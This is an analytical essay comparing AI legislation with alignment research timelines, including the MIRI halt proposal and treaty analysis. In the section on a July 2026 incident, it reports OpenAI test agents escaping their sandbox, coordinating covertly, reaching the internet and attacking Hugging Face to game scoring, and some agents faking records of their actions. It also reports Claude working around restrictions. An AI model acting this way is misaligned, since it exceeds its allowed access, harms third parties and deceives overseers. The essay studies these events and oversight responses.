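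A skeptic can fairly say that laws like these are weak evidence of how long a strong law would take, and what happened to the stronger proposals supports this. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York dropped its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, an earlier requirement for outside audits, and most of its fines. Of the four laws, only the EU's gives an enforcer the power to have a model withdrawn, and that power took more than five years to arrive. The EU's fines can also be much larger. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $300 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

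But the AI Act is a poor guide to how long a narrow law with strong powers would take, because it also covers toys, lifts, biometric systems and deepfakes. SB 1047 is a better guide. It passed the California legislature in under seven months and failed because the governor vetoed it. Opposition stopped the stronger American proposals, although the legislative process left plenty of time to pass them.

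Opposition still delays a law if supporters have to try again every year. Suppose a strong bill has a one in four chance of passing each year, and the version that passes binds companies a year after it is introduced. If the median time to powerful AI is three years, the bill has a 49 percent chance of binding companies before powerful AI arrives. If its yearly chance of passing is only one in ten, that falls to 28 percent, slightly below the 31 percent for a five-year research program. The yearly odds can change suddenly, since an accident or a new governor can make a hopeless bill likely to pass. Including the chance of failure also corrects for a bias in the lead times above, which come only from bills that passed.

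The weaker laws can make a stronger one easier to pass and enforce. They turn a company's safety promises into legal duties. Illinois, for example, can fine a company that breaks its own framework. They also create reporting channels and offices that a later law could use, and New York's law includes a power to write further rules without going back to the legislature. Illinois has already brought back the outside audits that New York gave up. But this approach is slow. The first Illinois audits will take place in 2028, perhaps around the time OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

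The objection that disclosure laws wouldn't prevent a catastrophe also applies to the fast research methods. Anthropic's safety classifiers stop users from getting help with weapons, but they can't detect whether a model has hidden goals. Anyone who leaves disclosure laws out of the comparison for this reason should also leave out the classifiers, and compare strict laws with slower research methods like debate.

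## After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: how fast companies and lawmakers responded

People who work on AI policy often expect a serious accident to make strict laws easier to pass. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The public learned about OpenAI's role only a day after the company did, so the responses of companies and lawmakers can be compared from almost the same starting date.

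### The incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could attack software. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its products to see what the models could do. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. Agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for help on other companies' systems. On 11 July they started running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 19 July they also controlled one of OpenAI's research clusters.

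Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the attack independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, but still tried to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never included. Some agents refused to take part because they recognized that the attack was wrong, but others carried on despite recognizing this.

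Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July, day 0 in this table. Some of the company measures began before the company described them.

| Day | Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 July | OpenAI announces stricter controls on its research systems | |
| 2 | 23 July | | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
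| 8 | 29 July | Outside investigators begin work at OpenAI | |
| 36 | 26 August | OpenAI reports wider monitoring and a pause in some training | |
| 56 | 15 September | | Senators press for a vote on a testing bill; the president opposes new rules |
| 80 | 9 October | Anthropic reports suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations | |
| 86 | 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for six METR staff | |
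| 118 | 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors at about this time | California sues OpenAI |
| 137 | 5 December | | Congress has still passed no law on the most advanced models |

### What the companies changed

Most of the early changes were operating decisions that needed no research. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the stricter controls would slow its research. Within a week it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model that drove most of the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that the pause for Astra, OpenAI's next model, lasted two weeks and a larger training run stayed on hold. The break-in was one of several reasons. Sam Altman told Heath that several unreleased models showed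 "various degrees of misalignment", and OpenAI was also worried about how capable Astra would be.

The wider monitoring depended on research that OpenAI had already done. Its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but nobody had turned it on for these evaluations. By 26 August, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reported in October that the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

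OpenAI calculated that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is generous, since OpenAI had improved those monitors with this incident in mind. But even the July version would probably have been better than nothing, and OpenAI could have turned it on at any time.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. Researchers still sometimes need to test models without these protections to learn what they can do. But they can keep monitoring on while they measure a model's full hacking ability, so leaving it off gained them very little.

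New research would have to produce agents that stay within their limits without being forced to. OpenAI started creating training tasks that reward a model for reporting a broken problem or stopping safely, and others that teach it to distrust instructions from agents without authority over it. By late August, OpenAI was building some of this work into its next models. But training against the mistakes of July does not show that an agent will behave well when it faces a different temptation, and OpenAI warned that future incidents might not resemble this one.

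A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document a large training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models hard to predict. A company can require the document by changing how it operates, but writing a convincing one depends on science that does not exist yet.

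Anthropic's main change was also an operating decision. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. This removes the immediate danger but doesn't make Claude any more likely to follow restrictions. It also makes the evaluations less realistic, which matters because models can often recognize a test.

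### Letting outsiders in

METR and Redwood's investigators first worked at OpenAI from 29 to 31 July and returned twice in August, for six days in total. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. This was too much for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, although these were often unreliable. Some of the records were unreliable too, because in about 7 percent of those the investigators checked, the agent had successfully faked some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

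OpenAI gave the investigators access quickly, but it chose the period they could investigate, excluded its own response to the incident from the inquiry and could remove any nonpublic information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where the report noted otherwise, and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting choices. One critic wanted legislation to force companies to accept independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

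Soon after the break-in, METR called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, The Decoder reported. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would voluntarily track and disclose misbehavior, and included six reports.

Outside access became more permanent in the autumn. Anthropic said it could not veto the reports of the six METR staff, though it could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. None of this required a new scientific result, so the companies could have done it before July.

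### Congress after the break-in

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, but most of the work on it came earlier. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page draft of a broader AI bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act to that draft. The July bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

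The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A weak federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, because California's SB 53 is already in force and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January.

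The main push in Congress came eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It may have been more a response to a series of grim warnings from AI industry leaders, which NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) connected to the new urgency. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Another bipartisan proposal would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down.

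The people who could have arranged votes mostly did not want to, or did not expect to succeed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several obstacles:

- President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies.
- Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China.
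- John Thune, who led the Republican majority in the Senate, was working on a bill of his own but had not released it and did not know whether it would get anywhere.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action, but most members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. According to NPR, Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one about electricity costs.

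After the elections, lawmakers had one less excuse to wait, but they still disagreed over which committees should write the law. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a late-November New York Times report on the dispute. Several committees in each chamber have some authority over AI, and their leaders compete to control the legislation. The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had said in September that the FRONTIER Act would not advance. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a new select committee on AI to get around such disputes.

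Trahan and Obernolte meanwhile published a revised outline of their bill. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. The government could order developers to correct serious risks they had not addressed. Three other House members released an outline for a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November.

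Faisal blames the committees more than any disagreement about policy, but his article gives reasons to doubt this. Members still disagree about whether safety testing should be compulsory and whether a federal law should override state laws. Deciding which committee goes first would not resolve either question or get the president's signature.

As of early December, the sponsors have about a month to pass their bills before the current Congress ends on 3 January and any unpassed bills lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and Faisal expects new committee chairs who favor stronger oversight. Sponsors can reintroduce the old texts, but the bills will need new committee votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him will take two-thirds of each chamber.

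### Can a crisis speed up laws but not science?

Some people think accidents help legislation much more than they help research, because legislators can choose to vote sooner after an accident, but experiments still take just as long to run. If this is right, someone whose median estimate for powerful AI is three years away, and who expects a serious accident before then, has a reason to work on legislation.

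Since the break-in, Congress has had three times as long as it took to pass the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, and it has passed nothing on the most advanced AI. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the break-in was a much smaller shock. Nobody died, and the agents obtained only limited private data. The president also opposed legislation, whereas the president in 2001 had asked for it.

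The 2008 financial crisis is a better guide to which laws a crisis can speed up. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, but took another 21 months to pass its overhaul of financial regulation. A power to shut down a dangerous model is closer to the rescue because it could be short and temporary, but most of the FRONTIER Act is closer to the overhaul, with its new federal office, audits and different duties for different companies.

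Crises can also speed up science. Regulators authorized the first Covid vaccines less than a year after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than usual. Companies overlapped stages they would normally do one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. But the researchers were building on decades of earlier work, which money and urgency probably could not have replaced.

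In July, after the break-in, OpenAI thought the agents had been trying to steal solutions to the test. Within five weeks, METR had evidence that the agents were focused more on the scoring. This was a small advance in understanding why agents misbehave, and it came quickly because OpenAI provided the data and AI helped to read it. It doesn't show how to train agents that would never misbehave this way.

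Turning on a monitor that already works should be compared with a government using a power it already has. A new federal law should be compared with a reliable way to train agents that stay within their limits, and as of early December neither exists. Comparing the monitor with the federal law makes technical work look much faster because it sets the last step of one process against the whole of another.

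The simple model from the first section can show how much it helps to have something ready. Suppose a law can pass only after a severe accident, and the median wait for one is *C* years. Once the accident happens, the law takes *L* years to bind. If the median wait for powerful AI is *M* years, and the timing of the accident does not depend on the timing of the AI, the law's chance of binding in time is

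*M* / (*M* + *C*) × 2^(−*L*/*M*).

With three-year medians for both, a law that takes two years after the accident has a 31 percent chance of arriving in time. If preparing the text beforehand saves a year, the chance rises to 40 percent. That is better than the 28 percent for the previous section's bill, which had a one in ten chance of passing each year, but it is a poor reason to wait for an accident. The accident might be too small to change any votes, as the Hugging Face break-in may have been, or so large that the law comes too late. The same calculation applies to a safety method that companies will adopt only after something goes wrong.

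### Do companies move faster because they decide alone?

OpenAI could pause its training without anyone's permission, while a federal law must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature. This surely explains part of the difference in speed, but not why OpenAI was so slow before 19 July. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert that led to the discovery of the attack. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board. They repaired the system and let the evaluations continue.

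Anthropic had a similar delay. One of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and Fortune reported that the police complained about the two months the company took to detect and report it. A company that can decide alone still has to get the warning to someone who can act on it. OpenAI has since clarified its rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

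Some parts of government can also act alone. California sued OpenAI without waiting for a new law. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. By October, the European Union's AI Office was using its new powers to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. These responses took months, while OpenAI's took days, and a lawsuit may take years to change anything. But they were faster than Congress. This fits the idea that speed depends more on how many people have to agree than on whether they work for a company or a government.

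OpenAI also had the records of what its agents did, while lawmakers had to wait until 26 August for the full reports. Its own systems were under attack too, so it had strong reasons to act even if it cared little about anyone else's systems.

A company acting alone is less helpful when the whole industry needs to change. OpenAI's new monitoring did not cover Anthropic's agents, and Anthropic did not report cutting off those agents' internet access until 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. METR had already found dozens of incidents across all the major companies. A law could require all of them to take the same precautions from the same day, and would prevent them from quietly dropping those precautions when the expense grew.

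Lawmakers could easily act faster than companies next time. A company close to releasing a profitable model might hesitate to stop it, and a new Congress with an agreed text might pass it in weeks.

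## Slowing AI development so that research has time: MIRI's change of strategy

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused training of its next model for two weeks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments everywhere to stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades.

### Why MIRI put policy first

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build AI smarter than people as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. They dropped that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began its last big research push in 2017. Three years later Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the push had "largely failed".

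In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would still do some technical work, but had become more doubtful that this work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

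MIRI called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. It had become less hopeful about a technical solution, and during 2023 the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected.

MIRI's argument uses short timelines against research, but its pessimism depended mostly on a belief that alignment is very hard. In a poll in the fall of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. With that median, the simple model from the first section gives a five-year research program a 68 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance falls to 10 percent only if the program takes about 30 years. Someone who thinks alignment needs five years of work could therefore accept MIRI's timelines and still choose research.

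Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She expected more from influencing AI companies than from major regulation within one to three years. A commenter on the announcement thought alignment might be solvable within ten years, because only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of whom shared the same assumptions.

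### The off switch and the halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, turned the new strategy into a list of about 400 research questions. They distinguish a halt, which is a decision by governments to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, from the "off switch" needed to carry it out, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure, such as ways to monitor large collections of AI chips. They think people who disagree about whether AI development should stop now could still agree to build the off switch.

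They compare a halt with three other futures: a US government project to build powerful AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. They judge that only a halt would avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. But they acknowledge that it would be hard to bring about, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, since somebody still has to make AI safe before the halt can end. They warn that this could take "decades of dedicated research".

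An off switch would save time after an accident. In the previous section's example, a law that took two years to bind after a severe accident had a 31 percent chance of arriving in time. If governments had an off switch ready and could use it within three months, the chance would be 47 percent.

MIRI has since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe AI. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the draft mainly limits the scale of AI training and restricts some kinds of research.

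Support for slowing AI development grew in 2026. In June, MIRI was still campaigning for a global halt and welcomed a statement in which Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". PBS reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. By the autumn, according to MIRI, AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown. These statements do not amount to a treaty, and Senator Bernie Sanders said in April that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

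### Using the window and changing it

Most research uses the time left before advanced AI arrives without adding to it. A pause would add time, which helps every project still under way, including those unknown to anyone campaigning for the pause.

Suppose that governments stop AI development for *D* years and that it then resumes at its old pace. A project that takes *L* years, and finishes after the halt has ended, is exposed to the risk of powerful AI arriving for only *L* − *D* years. If the median wait without a halt is *M* years, its chance of finishing in time is

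2^(−(*L* − *D*)/*M*).

A halt as long as the median wait therefore doubles the chance. But a project that finishes before the halt begins gains nothing, and one that finishes during the halt gains only part of the benefit. This table shows the effect of a three-year halt when the median wait is three years:

| Length of project | No halt | Halt begins after 1 year | Halt begins after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
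| 1 year | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 5 years | 31% | 63% | 40% |
| 10 years | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The figures account for the risk that powerful AI arrives before the halt, but otherwise assume that the halt will happen. If there is only a 10 percent chance that governments agree to the halt after one year, the five-year project's chance rises from 31 to 35 percent.

A small increase in the odds of a halt can be worth a lot because it helps many projects at once. Shortening one five-year project by a year raises its chance of finishing in time by about 8 percentage points. Making the early halt 1 percentage point more likely raises every such project's chance by about 0.3 points. If the projects are equally valuable, the more likely halt is worth more than the shortened project once there are more than 26 of them.

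The table also shows how long a halt MIRI needs. If alignment takes 30 years, a three-year halt is almost useless, and it would take a 27-year halt to give the work an even chance.

### Should researchers work on buying time?

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers work on "buying time". They guessed that about 20 percent were doing so. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and thought current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

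Larsen and colleagues argued that the best alignment researchers might each be 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one. A typical researcher could therefore contribute more by delaying AGI, which gives the best researchers more time, than by doing research. Larsen and colleagues also thought many people who were unlikely to invent a new approach to alignment could still design convincing experiments or explain the dangers to AI companies.

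Much of this work to buy time was technical, so doing it doesn't always mean leaving research for politics. One of their examples was Beth Barnes's project (later METR) to test models for dangerous abilities. If a test revealed something alarming, a company might delay a model and warn its competitors.

One objection is that far more people work on advancing AI than on alignment. One critic guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI's abilities. If everyone in each group contributed equally, canceling out one person's work for a year would delay AI by a 30,000th of a year, or about 18 minutes. The same effort spent on alignment would add a 300th of the field's yearly research. Someone would therefore have to be 100 times as good at slowing AI as at alignment research to justify switching from research.

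The reply was that a year spent on buying time needs to delay powerful AI by only a 300th of a year, or about 29 hours, to break even. A person who helps to pass a law or persuades a company to wait could do far more than offset one engineer's work. Having many people on the other side makes such successes harder but doesn't rule them out. The break-even delay also gets shorter as the alignment field grows. With the 600 technical staff in the 2025 count, it would be about 15 hours.

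These averages don't show that most campaigns probably won't delay AI at all. A researcher with a promising idea also gives up more than the average by leaving it. Larsen and colleagues accepted this, and wanted people with promising approaches to the hardest problems to continue.

### Dickens's model of research and policy

Michael Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, tried to compare donations to alignment research with donations to policy work. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that people would spend only $1 billion on it. A donation to research can determine whether alignment gets solved only if total spending is close to the amount needed.

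Dickens was very unsure of the cost, so his model left a reasonable chance that it would be low enough for research to succeed, despite the hundredfold gap. Overall, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research in the model, and over 1,000 times as cost-effective with somewhat more pessimistic inputs. Research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to even.

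Dickens calls the numbers made up. He also chose policy before building the model, and says he would have changed the model if it had given a different result. The result therefore adds little evidence that policy is better, but the model's inputs help show what the choice depends on.

One of the most important inputs is the chance that alignment is cheap. By default, the model gives a 25% chance that it costs less than $1 billion and a 25% chance that it costs more than $1 trillion. When Dickens raised the lower figure to $10 billion, the value of extra research money dropped to about zero. This narrower range matches the guess in his text, a median of $100 billion. The default range has a median of about $32 billion, because the median of a log-normal distribution is the geometric mean of the lower and upper figures.

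A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that people spend exactly $1 billion:

| Likely range of costs | Share of outcomes in the range | Chance that $1 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 50% | 25% |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | 50% | 9% |
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 90% | 5% |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | 90% | 0.05% |

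If the range covers half of the outcomes, as Dickens says his does, narrowing it lowers the value of an extra dollar by only about 24 percent, compared with 97 percent if it covers 90 percent of outcomes. So his stated range alone doesn't bring the value near zero, and some other part of his model must contribute. Nobody has the data to settle which distribution is right.

The comparison also depends on a guess about how much a donation improves the odds of a useful policy. If policy donations were a third as effective as Dickens assumed, the threefold advantage he gives them would disappear.

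AI agents could also change the answer, since they greatly reduce the effort some research takes. If they cut the effort needed to solve alignment to a tenth, the 9 percent chance in the table would rise to 25 percent. But they would help only as far as people could trust and check their work. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, still couldn't see how the chance of extinction could be below 25 percent on the current course, and thought that solving alignment in time would be a matter of luck.

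### A treaty could be slower than the research

A policy to slow AI development has to take effect before advanced AI arrives, and treaties can take a very long time. Formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997. If the median timeline for advanced AI is three years, a treaty that takes 17 years has a 2 percent chance of taking effect in time, compared with a 10 percent chance that a ten-year research program finishes in time.

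Some treaties take effect much faster. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect about two years after formal talks on it began. That gives a 63 percent chance. But countries had already signed a broader agreement on the ozone layer in 1985, and companies could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals. An agreement to halt AI would ask countries to give up a technology they expect to bring them wealth and military power.

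MIRI's draft treaty may save some time, but reaching agreement usually takes longer than drafting. Countries also need a way to catch cheating. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons program for years despite a treaty against it, which Joe Carlsmith cites as an example of what can happen without effective verification. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, discusses the case in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, his term for any deliberate slowing or steering of AI development.

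Carlsmith thinks chips make AI easier to control than many other technologies, since a few companies dominate the supply of the most advanced chips and large data centers are hard to hide. Better algorithms are harder to control. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years.

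The estimate is uncertain. Each halving likely takes between 5 and 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power would need between 17 months and almost four years. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if they had better AI agents. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold a pause for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts about decades.

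A halt of only a few years would be a problem for MIRI, because it would barely help with research that takes 30. It is a smaller problem for people who think the research could be much quicker.

### Early or late?

Larsen and colleagues thought a delay would be most valuable just before AGI. By then there would be more alignment researchers, they would know more about the systems they had to align, and AI assistants might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022.

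Waiting to pause is risky because powerful AI may arrive first. With a three-year median, there is a 37 percent chance that it arrives within two years. If a one-year pause starting two years from now would be worth five ordinary years of research, that risk reduces its expected value to about three. Waiting is better than pausing now if AI makes the later year at least 1.6 times as productive and a pause is equally likely to happen at either time.

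The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in reply to Dickens. He wanted people to prepare now for a later pause, during a period of very fast AI progress, when the danger would be more obvious and companies could move their AI agents from capabilities work to alignment. He also worried that campaigning too early would antagonize AI companies. He thought a lot might depend on whether executives assigned 10 or 20 percent of those agents to alignment, and that they might assign fewer if they associated alignment with political opponents.

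This is a reason to build the off switch early even if nobody should use it yet. Some technical plans need the same preparation. Bowman's repeated audits, for example, might require regulation to give developers enough time. A late pause also leaves little room for error, because if AI progress is fast enough, a government that takes three months to decide could miss most of the period in which a pause would have helped.

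### Slowing only the careful

A rule that slows only the more careful developers could make things worse, because a less careful one might build powerful AI first. Larsen considered this risk the strongest argument against buying time. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues thought the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, a lead that would allow only a short delay.

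The same worry applies to countries. Carlsmith uses an example to show that a country's best choice can depend on what its rival does, though people often conclude that each will race regardless. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, and 60 percent if a rival does. If both go slowly, the chance is 10 percent. When the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. When the rival goes slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction but would give your country more influence over the future if people survive.

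Whether that exchange is worth it depends on how bad you think a future led by the rival would be. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a future led by your country 1, and a future led by the rival *v*. If both countries wait and the outcome is halfway in value between those two futures, the expected value is 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Rushing alone is worth 0.5. Waiting is better if *v* is above about 0.11, so you could think a future led by the rival was only an eighth as good as one led by your country and still prefer to wait.

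In this example each country wants to do what it expects the other to do, so they could get stuck in a race that neither wants. A treaty would help by giving each country reason to expect the other to hold back. But Carlsmith points out that some leaders may not believe the risk is real, and they would rush even if everyone else waited. MIRI has compiled statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures that it thinks show a willingness to cooperate, though such statements are much easier to make than inspections are to accept.

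### Carlsmith's case for doing both

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to slow AI but rejects the view that people worried about its dangers should abandon technical work. He argues that AI systems could do much more alignment research than human researchers, who are scarce and slow, but that even AI systems will need time to do it. He thinks a pause of a few years would be valuable because it would cover the period when alignment research could progress fastest.

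Carlsmith also thinks delay has drawbacks, because civilization would meanwhile face other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that safe superintelligence might help prevent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed all of that risk, a year of delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He expects the first years of delay to lower it by much more than this, but perhaps not if the delay continues for decades.

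A harder problem is that an organization powerful enough to stop AI projects everywhere could abuse that power, especially if one country or group of countries controlled both the enforcement and the best AI. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where an agency can approve or reject a company's safety case without building AI itself. This would be difficult for an international agency, because a US company would have to show its secrets to inspectors who might pass them to China.

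Much of the disagreement with MIRI is about who would use the extra time. Soares and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky think people at current levels of intelligence should not attempt alignment, and want to make some people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. He would rather have AI agents do alignment research during the pause, so his version of the pause has to leave researchers with capable models and enough chips to run them. This makes cheating harder to detect, because the same chips and agents could be used to make AI more powerful.
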